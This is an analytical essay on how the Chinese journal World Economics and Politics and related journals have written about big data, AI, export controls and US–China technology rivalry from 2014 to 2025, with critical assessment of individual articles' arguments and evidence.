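# The Chinese journal World Economics and Politics on AI and US–China technology rivalry

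## The journal, and its writing on technology before 2018

*World Economics and Politics* (世界经济与政治) is a monthly Chinese journal of international relations published by the Institute of World Economics and Politics (IWEP), part of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research academy. Its authors cover international relations theory, Chinese diplomacy, strategy and the world economy. Since the trade war of 2018, they have also written about digital technology and artificial intelligence as objects of rivalry between China and the United States. Their earlier views are the baseline for judging how far the trade war changed their thinking.

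### Standing, review and namesakes

The journal ranks near the top of its field in China. The editors report in their call for papers (*世界经济与政治约稿启事*), which mentions honours up to 2015, that the National Social Science Fund chose the journal in 2012 for the first group it subsidised. They also claim a leading position in the ranking systems of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and of Nanjing, Peking and Wuhan universities. The university rankings are more independent evidence, because the Academy is the journal's parent body.

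The journal has an impact factor of 2.132, or roughly two citations a year for each recent article, according to the database record for Yang Mingjie's *从人工智能治理看总体国家安全观的理论贡献* (2024), an article on AI governance and national security. The figure is undated. The record also lists the journal as included in the main Chinese citation index for the social sciences and Peking University's list of core journals.

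Outside scholars review submissions anonymously. Cai Cuihong (2014), in *国际关系中的大数据变革及其挑战* (*The Reform of Big Data and Its Challenges in International Relations*), thanks the journal's reviewers for suggesting revisions. The article's copy deadline was March 2014 and it appeared in the fifth issue of that year, so an author can publish a topical argument within a couple of months.

Several other journals have similar names. *Forum of World Economics and Politics* (世界经济与政治论坛) comes from an institute of the Jiangsu provincial academy of social sciences. Oriprobe, a distributor of Chinese periodicals, lists it as *Forum of World Economy & Politics* (ISSN 1007-1369), separately from *World Economics and Politics* (ISSN 1006-9550). *World Politics Studies* (世界政治研究) and 国际政治研究, a Peking University journal used for comparison below, are also separate publications.

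### What an article can show

Many of the authors work outside IWEP. In 2014, Cai was an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, and Yang works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank in Beijing. Their articles do not state the position of IWEP or the government.

The state still influences what the journal publishes. Cai had a grant from the National Social Science Fund for a project on cyber politics in US–China relations. In the call for papers, the editors promise to uphold a "correct ideological orientation", which in Chinese publishing means keeping to the Communist Party's line. They also commission some pieces, including Yang's, which was one of six invited for the tenth anniversary of Xi Jinping's "holistic approach to national security", a doctrine that extends security to fields such as the economy, technology and data. An invited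 anniversary essay is weaker evidence of independent thinking than an article whose author chose the question.

The reason to read such work anyway is that China's leaders publish little of their reasoning, while academics have to explain theirs. The journal's editors ask contributors for a clear question, a review of earlier research, and a new viewpoint, method or body of evidence. Arguments presented this way can differ, and readers can check them.

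In *China rises in an unstable world*, a study for the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, Alexis von Sydow (2026) applied this reasoning to about 60 texts. Von Sydow searched Chinese academic databases by keyword for forecasts from early 2022 onwards about China's place in the world, its relations with the United States and Russia, and the future of Europe. Most of the texts are academic articles and think tank reports, with occasional scholarly analysis from the news media. To count as a forecast, a passage had to make a plain statement about the future. Von Sydow mostly left out conditional claims ("if X, then Y").

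Distinguishing analysis from propaganda was harder. Von Sydow excluded texts that followed official statements too closely, and ostensibly scholarly texts that seemed to serve a state visit or a summit. Von Sydow paid extra attention to forecasts of politically unwelcome outcomes, because an author who only wanted to please the authorities would be unlikely to write them.

These rules are sensible, but von Sydow applied them case by case, so another reader might have kept a different 60 texts. Leaving out the most orthodox writing also makes the sample look more independent than Chinese scholarship as a whole. Von Sydow openly assumes that real analysis exists apart from publicity and policy needs, and that a reader can recover it from print. He concedes that inferring the leadership's beliefs from that analysis is a further, somewhat speculative step.

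Von Sydow's notes cite only three of the journal's articles, all from the second issue of 2023. One is a forecast for the decade to 2032 by Tang Shiping of Fudan University. The notes also list an English piece by Tang on the same theme in *China Daily*, a state newspaper, so scholarship and state publicity are less clearly separated than the selection rules imply.

Censorship is easiest to see in what the forecasters don't discuss. They consider the risk of war over Taiwan, but von Sydow found none who predicted whether Taiwan would become part of China or remain independent. They often call the future world multipolar, as Chinese officials do, but give most of their attention to two powers. They generally treat technical and economic development as the main cause of shifts in power, and almost all expect US–China rivalry to last. Every text in the study dates from 2022 or later, so it cannot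 show when Chinese scholars came to think this way.

Official vocabulary also needs careful reading. Chinese leaders speak of a "new round of techno-scientific revolution and industrial transformation". According to the Center for Strategic Translation's glossary entry of that name, they mean technologies with an economic effect comparable to that of steam power, electricity or the computer, and with the potential to overturn the existing global order. Cai wrote in 2014 of a new round of technological revolution, and cited the selected works of Jiang Zemin, a former Party leader, in a passage on democracy between states. Such borrowings show that an author is staying within accepted language, but the evidence and reasoning around them may still be the author's own.

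### Some terms

A mobile phone can illustrate three concepts in the journal's later articles. In a global value chain, the design, manufacture and sale of one product are spread across several countries. For example, engineers in California design the phone, a factory in Taiwan makes its processor, and workers in Zhengzhou assemble it. Network power is the leverage that comes from controlling a central point in a network. If only one factory can make the processor, a government with authority over that factory can hold up production of every phone that needs it. Digital power is the ability to influence others through control of data, networks, platforms or core digital technology. The owner of an app store has some digital power because it can cut off an app's new users by removing the app, even in countries where the owner has no office.

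Securitisation means treating an economic or technical matter as a security threat, which justifies exceptional measures. For example, a town might normally choose street cameras by price, but once officials argue that a foreign manufacturer could spy through them, they can exclude the cheapest bidder. Strategic competition is long-term rivalry between major powers across many fields, with consequences for the international order. A dispute over import duty on phones is part of strategic competition only if the same two governments are also contesting military influence and the rules that other countries will have to follow.

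### Technology before the trade war

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, exposed PRISM, the agency's programme for obtaining data from American internet companies. The journal's fifth issue of 2014 carried two articles on the politics of data and networks after that disclosure, one by Cai and the other by Shen Yi, also of Fudan.

Cai asked how big data would change relations between states. The term refers to collections of data too large and varied for ordinary software to process in a reasonable time. Cai argued that their value lies in the links between items that look worthless on their own. Cai expected data to become a traded good and an economic asset, so states would compete over it much as they had over steel and oil. Cai also expected the great powers to compete over "data sovereignty", a state's authority over data, as they had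 over land borders, the sea and the air.

Cai reasoned that data had military importance because it could be used for prediction. By mining large volumes of information, a state could spot early signs of a threat, study another country's society and perhaps learn about its military installations. The leading example came from the United States, where the defence secretary signed a memorandum in 2011 naming seven research priorities, the first of which was a programme called "Data to Decisions".

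Cai then turned to inequality between states and distinguished a "data divide" from "data hegemony". A divide can arise from circumstances, since only some countries have the companies and analysts to use data. Hegemony involves more intent by the strongest state. Cai's figures are for around 2012. American sites made up 72 per cent of the world's 50 leading websites, against 16 per cent for China and 6 per cent for Russia. China accounted for 13 per cent of the world's digital data, and Cai cited a forecast that its share would reach only 21 per cent by 2020.

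The figures establish an American lead, but Cai's definition of hegemony also requires intent, which a count of popular websites cannot show. The passages on law are more persuasive because they identify a specific way for commercial success to become state power. Cai pointed out that the Patriot Act allowed the US government to obtain information held by American companies or in American data centres without the consent of the people concerned, and sometimes without their knowledge. Cai named no Chinese law on government access to data, even though the article claims, drawing on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, that every state has an interest in controlling data to maintain its authority. The omission probably reflects the limits on what Chinese authors can print.

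The United States was also Cai's model. In March 2012 the Obama administration launched a $200 million initiative on big data research, which Cai treated as the point when a commercial activity became a national strategy. China had no equivalent. Cai wanted the government to provide central planning and common data standards so that regions and industries could share their data, and to train specialists. Cai also called for legal limits on collecting and retaining personal data, and warned that analysts who rely too heavily on data may construct enemies or crimes that do not exist.

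Cai concluded hopefully that China, which had followed passively in the computing waves of the 1980s and 1990s, stood at roughly the same starting line as everyone else in the third wave, cloud computing. It had more mobile and internet users than any other country, enough in Cai's view to support its own technical standards. This optimism is in some tension with the website figures a few pages earlier, but Cai implies that a new technology reduces the advantage of an old lead. The article describes no American attempt to stop China from catching up.

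Shen wrote about the governance of cyberspace and was concerned with who writes its rules, whereas Cai worried mostly about control of data. In the abstract, Shen argues that resources and capabilities in cyberspace are very unequal, and that sovereignty has become a leading issue in competition among great powers, which want to secure national advantage and also to shape the code of conduct for everyone else. Shen's idea of governance extends to key infrastructure, technologies and technical standards.

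The journal was therefore publishing on rivalry with the United States and American technological dominance four years before the trade war began in 2018. However, two articles from a single issue, both by Fudan scholars and both published within a year of Snowden's disclosures, cannot show how much attention the journal gave the subject.

Cai also seems to have become more pessimistic before the main tariffs took effect in July 2018. Cai (2018), *网络地缘政治* ("Cyber geopolitics"), an article in the first 2018 issue of 国际政治研究, analysed US–China relations online as a contest over territory and power. Cai argued that man-made barriers on the internet were coming to match geopolitical divisions, that militarisation raised the risk of conflict, and that the United States was leading the great powers in this direction. Cai still recommended that China work with other countries towards a "community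 of common destiny in cyberspace", an official slogan. The comparison with 2014 is loose, since the journal and the subject both differ.

Scholars who used the new technology in their research came to discuss it in terms of power too. Dong Qingling of the University of International Business and Economics works on conflict warning and the monitoring of opinion abroad. In Dong and Wang's *21世纪以来中国的大数据国际关系研究* (2019), an interview in 国际政治研究, Dong described contests between algorithms as a force behind future power struggles. The interview was published after the trade war had begun, so it is weak evidence of the earlier mood.

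In 2014, Cai worried that American agencies could see too much and that American companies were pressing too hard into the Chinese market. Customers of Chinese data centres were leaving for foreign ones, and Oracle and other firms were working to capture China's demand for cloud services. Cai does not raise the possibility that American suppliers might refuse to sell, and semiconductors play no part in the argument. Cai does not discuss artificial intelligence separately either, though a footnote describes the Pentagon's plans for autonomous systems that could operate and take decisions independently.

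## 2018 to 2021: technology as a contest over industry and hegemony

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and ZTE halted its main operations until Washington lifted the ban in July. The first large tariffs on Chinese goods took effect that month. In 2019 the Trump administration sanctioned ZTE and its larger rival Huawei to stop the spread of Chinese equipment and standards for 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. Ivan Danilin calls these the first systematic sanctions on the two companies in *米中テック戦争* ("The US–China tech war"), a chapter published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. In the two years to August 2020 the United States sanctioned 265 Chinese high-technology companies, according to An Weifu and Wang Shangjun (2023) in the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*.

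Cai and Wang Biye report in a later article on American policy that Chinese scholars generally trace the decline in technology relations to this trade conflict. In *US–China Strategic Competition*, a report for the British think tank Chatham House, Marianne Schneider-Petsinger, Jue Wang and colleagues (2019) also judged that the dispute went far beyond tariffs.

### Lei Shaohua on industrial policy

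Lei Shaohua of Peking University asked why the Trump administration kept escalating even though China had offered to narrow its trade surplus and buy more American goods. Lei concluded that great powers now compete mainly through industrial policy, meaning state support for industry, and through their capacity to invent technology and apply it across a full range of sectors. Lei considered territory, arms and total GDP less important.

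The argument appeared in the journal's fifth issue of 2019 as *超越地缘政治* ("Beyond geopolitics"), and in English as Lei's *Industrial Policy and the Great Power Competition* (*China Economist*, 2020). The English article is not labelled a translation, but it is very probably a shortened version of the Chinese one. Its title matches the Chinese subtitle, and another of the journal's authors, summarizing the Chinese article, lists the same decisive factors: industrial policy, cutting-edge technology and market size. In the English article, Lei cites a newspaper story consulted in February 2019, three months before the Chinese article came out, so much of the reasoning probably predates the main Huawei sanctions of May 2019.

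Lei argues that nuclear weapons have made war between great powers so destructive that an established power can no longer stop a rising one by fighting it, so the two compete over industry instead. Lei pictures industry as a pyramid, with energy and mining at the base, then labour-intensive manufacturing, then capital-intensive industry, and technology-intensive sectors at the top. A large country needs every layer. The top gives it technological leadership, but the lower layers provide jobs and the means to turn inventions into products, which matters because, as Lei writes, "Only the applied technology is technology".

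In Lei's account, globalisation broke up the American pyramid. Companies looking for cheaper production moved the lower layers abroad, and in 2010 China overtook the United States as the world's largest manufacturer. Lei insists that American companies chose to move these jobs, so emerging economies did not steal them.

During the first two industrial revolutions, private companies could afford to develop new technology, and competition forced them to do so. Lei argues that 5G, aerospace, supercomputers and artificial intelligence require so much research and infrastructure that private investors hold back. Companies that own the existing networks also resist technology that threatens their position. A state can share the risk by funding research and building infrastructure, after which companies compete to sell products. Their profits, and the taxes on them, pay for the next round of investment.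 A country that industrialises late also has an advantage, because it can copy what worked elsewhere and avoid the expensive mistakes.

This explains American behaviour better than the trade figures do. If Washington fears losing the top of the pyramid, larger Chinese purchases of American goods will not reassure it. Lei describes US policy as supporting American industries while suppressing foreign rivals, by closing the home market, restricting technology transfer and keeping rising powers out of markets abroad. The Huawei sanctions fit that description, although Lei could have revised the English text after they began.

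Lei's weakest evidence is the 5G example. Lei writes that rising powers have started to build 5G networks, while 4G does not yet cover all of the United States. That compares the start of one project with the completion of another, and Lei gives no figure for 4G coverage in China. Lei then quotes Ajit Pai, then chairman of the American telecoms regulator, who in January 2018 opposed a 5G network built and run by the federal government. But Pai was rejecting public ownership, and a government can support a network in other ways, many of which Lei counts as industrial policy elsewhere in the article. American carriers began selling 5G service in April 2019, months before Chinese carriers did. China went on to build the larger network, so the example may support the narrower claim that state-led investment speeds up deployment once a technology exists.

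Lei also describes the United States inconsistently, first as a free-market country that cannot invest directly in new infrastructure, and later as one whose government has adopted an industrial policy without precedent in its history. If both powers now use industrial policy, the outcome depends on whose policy is better, but Lei offers little help in judging that. Lei concedes that "government failures", meaning badly chosen targets or wasteful intervention, can leave a country worse off than no intervention, but names no failed Chinese programme and gives no test for spotting one in advance.

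Still, Lei reverses the roles that Cai gave the two countries in 2014. Cai wanted Beijing to learn from Washington's national strategy for big data, whereas Lei presents state-led development as the stronger model and Washington as returning to it.

### Wu Xinbo on strategic competition

A year after Lei's article, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University cited it in support of a broader and calmer argument. In *论中美战略竞争* ("On Sino-U.S. Strategic Competition"), published in the journal's fifth issue of 2020, Wu (2020) defines strategic competition as an advanced form of competition between states. In it, regional or global powers contest status, values and the international order as well as material strength, and the effects reach other countries. Drawing on the scholar Yang Yuan, Wu adds that great powers now compete for influence mostly by offering benefits, because nuclear deterrence and the norm of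 sovereignty limit the use of force. Wu distinguishes strategic competition from "strategic rivalry" (战略竞逐), in which each side also sees the other as an actual or potential military threat.

Wu calls competition benign when a state aims to improve its own abilities and malign when it aims to weaken its opponent. The distinction is hard to draw in technology. A subsidy for Chinese chip factories would improve China's abilities and might also bankrupt a foreign producer. An American export ban might both protect a military lead and hold back Chinese industry.

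Wu distinguishes economic, geopolitical and political competition, and places technology under the first. Wu sorts the Trump administration's economic thinking into three camps. Economic nationalists wanted a smaller trade deficit and more factories at home, and used tariffs to pursue both. Economic liberals wanted easier access to the Chinese market and better protection of intellectual property. Either approach could have increased trade between the two countries. Economic realists, who had the support of the security establishment, wanted to prevent trade from strengthening a rival, so they favoured limits on technology exports, Chinese investment and joint research. These differences help explain why Washington pressed China to buy more American goods while refusing to sell it some of the most advanced ones.

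Wu thought the technology measures would do more damage than the tariffs, which attracted the most attention. The measures would slow Chinese growth, which depended increasingly on innovation. They would also push China to put more money and determination into developing its own core technology, reversing a pattern of cooperation dating from a 1979 science agreement. Wu also saw the danger of a "technological cold war", in which countries would divide into camps with separate 5G standards and the split might spread to investment, trade and finance.

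This was a change of view within the journal. Wu and Zhu Feng had both written there in 2013 that US–China competition centred on the Asia-Pacific. In 2020, Wu argued that economic competition had existed under Bush and Obama, but that the Trump administration made it strategic.

Even then, Wu denied that the two countries were fighting over hegemony. Writing in the same journal, Yan Xuetong in 2010 and Zhu in 2013 had seen a struggle for leadership. Wu argues that the countries are competing over economic strength and the capacity to govern society well, partly because nuclear weapons and globalisation have reduced the value of military power, and partly because China has chosen peaceful development. The evidence for China's choice is thin, because Wu judges American aims by strategy documents, speeches and sanctions, but Chinese aims mostly by official statements that China will never seek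 hegemony.

Wu expected neither side to win outright. China's influence would grow without replacing America's. Even if China's economy became larger, the United States would keep relative advantages in science, finance, innovation, higher education and military strength. Wu thought the pattern of competition emerging in 2020 could shape relations for 20 to 30 years.

Wu's advice is mostly diplomatic and military. Wu wants regular summits and strategic dialogues, notification of major military activities, working crisis hotlines, and restraint about turning a conflict of interests into one of ideology. Wu proposes nothing comparable for technology, such as an agreed limit on export bans or a procedure for disputes over a company like Huawei. This is a serious gap, because the article finds the greatest damage in technology.

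### How a technical lead becomes power

Wu finished the article in March 2020. Two months later the United States announced that it would block Huawei from obtaining chips made with American technology, and China threatened measures against Qualcomm and other American suppliers. In *미중 기술패권경쟁의 의미* ("The meaning of US–China competition for technological hegemony"), a brief for the Asan Institute in Seoul, Park Ji-young (2020) described the exchange as a contest in which force would count for more than rules.

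Neither Lei nor Wu explains how such a measure could work. Huawei's engineers design a chip for a 5G base station, and a factory in Taiwan makes it. The seller and the customer are both outside the United States, but the factory uses American software and machines that it cannot easily replace.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the American political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, offers a general explanation. Economic networks tend to grow unevenly, so a few points end up with far more connections than the rest. A government with legal authority over such a point can gather information from the network or shut an opponent out, if its institutions and norms allow it to use that authority for coercion. In the base station's supply chain, the central points are the American makers of software and machines. Washington has authority over them, and its export laws let it set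 conditions on what foreign factories produce with their tools.

This theory is hard to reconcile with Lei's pyramid. Lei believes a great power needs every industry. If Farrell and Newman are right, a country can have great leverage with only a few industries, as long as others depend on them. The United States had lost much of the manufacturing that Lei considers essential, yet it could still interrupt a Chinese company's supply of chips from a factory in Taiwan. Lei's emphasis on market size does help explain China's reply. China could threaten Qualcomm with the loss of a large market, but a manufacturer can often survive longer without a customer than it can operate without a vital part.

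In the same issue as Wu's article, Ren Lin and Huang Yutao wrote about technology and the rise and fall of hegemonic powers. In their abstract, they set out to explain the connection through the interplay of state and market. The chip sanctions show why an explanation needs both. Companies built the American lead while selling their tools, and the government then used that lead for its own purpose, which reduced the companies' sales somewhat. Each time the government does this, it also gives foreign customers a reason to find other suppliers, which is the reaction Wu predicted in China.

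A state can hold technical power without cutting others off. Shen Yi, who wrote about cyberspace governance for the journal in 2014, later worked with Gong Yunmu on an account of willing dependence. In *技术权威与数字时代的国际技术竞争* ("Technological authority and international technology competition in the digital age"), published in another Chinese journal, 国际安全研究, Shen and Gong (2023) argue that a leading state can attract followers by locking in a path of technical development and its rules. For example, if a country buys Huawei base stations, its technicians train on them and its later purchases have to work with them, so changing supplier becomes expensive. The advantage lasts until a disruptive technology makes the old equipment obsolete.

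On this view, Chinese influence would grow with every base station Huawei sold abroad. The American sanctions used control over chipmaking tools, one part of the supply chain, to prevent China from gaining a lasting position in another.

### Zheng Yu on catching up

In the journal's November 2019 issue, six months after Lei's article, Zheng Yu, also of Fudan, still treated supply chains mainly as a way for poorer countries to industrialise. Zheng (2019), in *全球化、工业化与经济追赶* ("Globalisation, industrialisation and economic catch-up"), argues that a country can now enter the world market by making components, without first building a complete industrial system. Zheng acknowledges that companies at the top of a value chain squeeze those at the bottom, and cites the economist Ha-Joon Chang's argument that rich countries use international rules to "kick away the ladder" they once climbed. But Zheng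 thinks poorer countries can still industrialise through supply chains, and that China's growth has given them more opportunities to do so.

Zheng also tests industrial policy against historical cases, which Lei does not do. From the 1950s, many governments in Latin America and Africa protected domestic industry behind high tariffs, and ended up with inefficient companies and heavy debts. Governments in East Asia also protected industry, but gave larger subsidies to companies that performed better. Zheng concludes that industrialisation is no cure-all, and that success depends on whether a government keeps learning and adopts policies that suit the country.

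Lei and Zheng also differ on American decline. Lei stresses the movement of factories abroad. Zheng, drawing on earlier research, attributes the loss of manufacturing jobs in rich countries mainly to higher productivity and changes in what people buy. Manufacturing's share of American employment fell from 22.4 per cent in 1970 to 8.9 per cent in 2007. If machines replaced many of those workers, the fall in employment exaggerates the loss of industrial capacity. But manufacturing's share of American output also fell, from 23.5 to 13.1 per cent, so Lei's concern has some basis.

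The article's main evidence comes from trade between China and Africa. Zheng asks whether China's rise as the "world's factory" drove African manufacturers out of business. Between 2000 and 2017, African exports to China grew by an average of 15.4 per cent a year, compared with 5.7 per cent for African exports overall. Manufactured exports to China grew by 13.2 per cent a year, more than twice the rate for African manufactured exports in general. Exports of intermediate goods, which factories elsewhere use to make other products, grew by 19.3 per cent. Zheng takes this as a sign that African producers were joining global value chains and that their industries complemented China's.

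The figures are less encouraging than they look. Growth rates were high partly because exports started from a small base, with China buying only 2 per cent of African exports in 2000. Manufactured exports to China grew more slowly than total exports there, so their share shrank. Primary products, such as oil and ores, still made up 77 per cent of what Africa sold to China, while manufactured goods made up 92 per cent of what it bought from China.

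Zheng then finds that African countries that trade more with China tend to have larger manufacturing sectors, in both jobs and output. The relationship is stronger for imports from China than for exports to it. Zheng infers that Chinese imports helped African industry, but a correlation cannot establish that. A country whose factories are already expanding will buy more Chinese machinery, and Zheng measures trade by its total value, which tends to be higher for large economies. Zheng acknowledges that the size of the effect needs further study.

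Zheng's figures for Europe's share of African exports are also inconsistent. The share rises from 16 to 22 per cent in the table but falls from 36 to 30 per cent in the text. The growth rates support the text, since exports to Europe grew more slowly than African exports overall. The table probably has Europe's shares swapped with those for trade between African countries. The figures for China are unaffected.

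The country examples are more informative than the averages. Ethiopia took in labour-intensive production that was leaving China and became one of the fastest-growing developing countries. South Africa, whose industries resemble China's more closely, faced stronger competition and lost manufacturing. Zheng therefore recommends different strategies for different countries, including industrial parks, the processing of raw materials, and services linked to manufacturing. Zheng discusses great-power rivalry only at the end, as a reason for China to look after its relations with developing countries.

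Zheng gives artificial intelligence a more definite role than Lei or Wu does. Lei lists it among expensive new technologies, and Wu omits it from a list of new arenas that includes 5G and the polar regions. Zheng warns that automation and AI could make labour-intensive production technology-intensive, which would close off the route Ethiopia was taking.

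## 2022 to 2026: export controls, national security and AI

The American sanctions of 2018 to 2020 targeted specific Chinese companies. In October 2022 the Biden administration went further and restricted exports to China of AI chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputer technology, as Chung Chih-tung records in a chapter for Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research. Within five months the journal had published an article on export controls and high-technology trade. By early 2025 it had also published on AI as a national security issue and as a tool for scholars.

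### Why the controls tie chips to AI

Developers train a large AI model by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, which takes thousands of specialised processors working together. The American company Nvidia designs the leading ones, and US export controls stopped it from selling its A100 and H100 processors to China.

A Chinese developer could try to get round such a ban by using processors made in China or renting computing power. In *美对华半导体管制的趋势、实施要点与中国因应* ("US semiconductor controls on China"), Yang Chao, Li Wei and He Jun (2024) describe how Washington tried to close both routes by restricting the machines, parts and design software that chipmakers need, as well as the rental of computing power. They see the target widening from 5G under Trump to AI under Biden, and the United States moving from acting alone to acting with allies. Li and He work at another institute of the Chinese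 Academy of Social Sciences, so concern with these controls extended beyond IWEP and its journal.

The Biden administration described its approach as "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a small number of critical technologies. A commentary from Fudan University objects that the yard kept growing as Washington added equipment, software and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors use. On this reading, the controls now target China's ability to produce frontier AI at all, rather than a particular product.

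### Song and Zhang on why trade continued

In the journal's third issue of 2023, Song Guoyou and Zhang Jiteng of Fudan University asked why the United States still sold China so much technology. In *Strategic Competition, Export Control and Sino-US High-Tech Products Trade*, they accept that Washington regards export controls as an important means of winning strategic competition. But they report in their abstract that trade in high-technology products was continuing and had even increased in some areas.

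They attribute this to American policy balancing security against development. Four factors shape each decision on whether to restrict a technology. The most important, the threat from China, favours restriction. The other three weigh against restriction: the benefit both countries gain from trade, China's ability to buy a substitute elsewhere, and its growing ability to make the product itself.

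If a machine used in chipmaking could help China build better weapons, that threat is a reason to ban its export. But the American manufacturer would lose revenue that it might have spent on research. If a Japanese company sells a similar machine, the ban would deprive China of little, and the American company would still lose a customer. If a Chinese company can already make one, the ban would achieve even less.

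This account is more useful than a simple story of decoupling because it suggests which products Washington should restrict first. Trade data can show that decoupling was far from complete, but they are weaker evidence for the explanation, since total trade could have held up for reasons unrelated to American restraint. Trade in high-technology products as a whole can grow while sales of the best AI processors stop. Bilateral trade also includes Chinese exports to the United States, which American export controls do not cover. When Nvidia lost permission to sell its best processors to China, it designed slower ones for that market, and those sales count as continuing trade even though they resulted from the controls.

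The timing is also a problem, because an article published in March 2023 could draw on only a few months of trade under the October 2022 rules. A better test would compare products. If substitution restrains Washington, controls should be looser on goods that China can buy from other countries than on goods that only American companies make.

Washington has sometimes responded to a substitute by trying to remove it. Chung describes reports in 2023 that the United States and the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced lithography machines, would further limit sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Substitution therefore depends partly on whether American allies cooperate with Washington. *网络性权力与美国主导的多边出口管制合作* ("Network power and US-led multilateral export control cooperation"), a 2023 article in the journal 国际关系研究, examines why the United States sometimes wins over a reluctant third country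 and sometimes fails. Its review of earlier research includes the view that applying export laws abroad is a sign of decline, because a truly dominant power would not need to do it.

Self-reliance is more complicated than Song and Zhang's scheme implies, because it can undermine another of their three restraints, lobbying by American companies. The more China makes for itself, the less it buys from those companies, and the less reason they have to lobby against controls. Chinese progress may also increase Washington's sense of threat, which the restraints are supposed to hold back.

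Two econometric studies help to show whether controls encourage self-reliance. In *出口管制对中国企业创新的影响研究* ("The effect of export controls on innovation by Chinese firms"), Yu Dianfan, Wang Jiaxi and Zhang Jiacai (2022) combined the US Entity List, a register of restricted foreign organisations, with customs and company data for 2010 to 2017. They found that controls hurt innovation in the short run. Affected companies imported lower-quality goods, did less business abroad and had less to spend on research. In the long run, the controls pushed Chinese companies to innovate independently. State-owned companies, heavy importers and companies early in the supply chain suffered most.

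Liu Bin and Li Qiujing (2023), in *美国对华出口管制与中国企业创新* ("US export controls and Chinese firms' innovation"), studied listed manufacturers from 2013 to 2021. They also found that controls reduced innovative output and that this effect faded. But companies in their sample immediately put more into innovation, and kept doing so. The studies' findings differ on research spending in the short run. One possible reason is that the later sample includes the trade war, when companies had more cause to expect and prepare for further sanctions.

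Both studies give some support to the idea that controls provoke a drive for self-reliance, though neither covers the October 2022 rules. Research spending is also a poor guide to success with the most advanced chips, because a company without the right lithography machine can spend much more and still fail to make a competitive AI processor.

Song (2023) was less reassuring that spring in *美国对华经贸政策与中美经贸关系新趋势* ("US economic policy towards China and new trends in economic relations"), published in another journal, 国际问题研究. Song argued that economic reasoning was losing influence in Washington, and that relations were still developing overall but showed signs of decline and decoupling in trade, finance and investment. In a text translated by CSIS, a Washington think tank, Song summarised American policy as "four highs": high subsidies, high tariffs, pressure on high technology and high-quality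 coordination with allies. Song wanted China to strengthen the economic side of American decision-making, but also approved of China's efforts to depend less on the United States. These aims conflict for the same reason that self-reliance conflicts with mutual benefit.

Events since 2023 partly support Song and Zhang's claim that the three restraints would discourage large-scale controls. The United States has not cut off all high-technology trade, but the restraints did not prevent controls from spreading to almost every stage of AI chip production. If only a general embargo would count against the theory, the theory is of little use for understanding AI controls, because a handful of products matter far more to AI than the total value of trade.

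In *地缘技术视角下的美国对华芯片遏压* ("US chip suppression of China from a geotechnological perspective"), Zhao Minghao (2023), also of Fudan, identifies three limits on American policy: struggles within the American chip industry, conflict between companies and the government, and disagreements with allies. This account fits the history of the controls somewhat better than one that weighs costs and benefits for the country as a whole. Nvidia can lose money from a ban that Washington still considers worthwhile, and the outcome depends on how much influence the company has.

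### AI as a security problem

In March 2024, a year after Song and Zhang's article, the journal published a discussion of national security with six contributions, one of which dealt with AI. Yang Mingjie's *从人工智能治理看总体国家安全观的理论贡献* examines Xi Jinping's holistic approach to national security through AI governance. The editors say in their introductory note that they want to deepen study of the doctrine and help establish national security as an academic discipline in China.

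This was the editors' choice as well as the author's. Song and Zhang treated security as one consideration to balance against economic development, whereas the 2024 discussion started from a security doctrine. That doctrine was so broad that it easily covered AI but gave little guidance on which AI risks deserve exceptional measures.

Peking University's 国际政治研究 (*Journal of International Studies*) addressed that question in its third issue of 2025. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, both of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, criticised the common comparison between AI and nuclear weapons in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy"). Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison had drawn on nuclear arms control for ideas about AI. In July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for an AI regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

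Su and Jia object that nuclear technology and AI spread differently. Nuclear technology came from secret, closely controlled laboratories and has a limited range of uses. AI depends more on open research and shared software, and its value comes from being applied in many fields. They compare AI with solar power, which suits loose organisation. They also draw on Jeffrey Ding's argument that a technology's spread through an economy can matter more than who masters it first. Electrification, for example, took about 50 years to produce a real rise in productivity.

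Su and Jia argue that the risks also differ. A nuclear inspector knows what the danger is but may not know where it is, while neither regulators nor developers can fully predict what will go wrong with AI. An agency built to count and guard known materials would therefore be a poor fit for AI. Su and Jia expect AI governance to remain a patchwork of national rules and international bodies.

Su and Jia also reject the comparison between today's rivalry and the Cold War. China and the United States depend heavily on each other economically, which the United States and the Soviet Union hardly did, and other countries now have more influence. They warn that the nuclear analogy quickly turns AI into a security issue, and cite the debate over whether OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek should release their models openly. Open release lets developers everywhere improve a model, but opponents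 fear it will help an adversary. Too much attention to AI could also lead governments to neglect the next important technology.

Their argument works better for software than for hardware. Anyone with a copy of an open model can pass it on, but very few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them. In this respect, AI hardware resembles nuclear material. Su and Jia come close to conceding this when they recommend controls on the components that allow AI to spread rather than on its final applications. The American chip controls follow a similar principle, although they are meant to preserve a national advantage as well as to reduce danger.

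In *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism"), published in the same issue, Qi Haotian of Peking University tries to explain why the same two countries cooperate on some uses of AI and compete over others. Qi classifies uses by how much harm they could do and how easily people can identify the risk in advance.

| | Risk easy to identify | Risk hard to identify |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | Joint regulation to prevent harm | Racing and confrontation |
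| Lower risk | Cooperative development | Cautious separation |

Climate analysis and epidemic forecasting are examples of cooperative development. Military systems that help commanders make decisions tend towards confrontation, because each side doubts the other's intentions and ability to manage the risk. Even rivals may agree on limits where a danger is serious and easy to recognise. Qi notes that Xi and Biden discussed AI safety in connection with nuclear weapons when they met in 2024, while Washington was still tightening technology restrictions.

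The scheme is helpful for such cases, but chips are hard to classify under it. The same processor can train a weather model or a military one, and an exporter has to decide whether to sell it before anyone knows how it will be used. Qi's categories describe applications, while the main American controls apply to chips, which all of them use. Governments may also disagree about how dangerous a use is, as Qi acknowledges.

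The three articles discussed here from the issue all list "non-traditional security" as their first keyword, so Peking University's journal also classes AI as a security issue. Su and Jia go further than the editors' note in *World Economics and Politics* by asking what scholars and governments lose when they treat AI this way.

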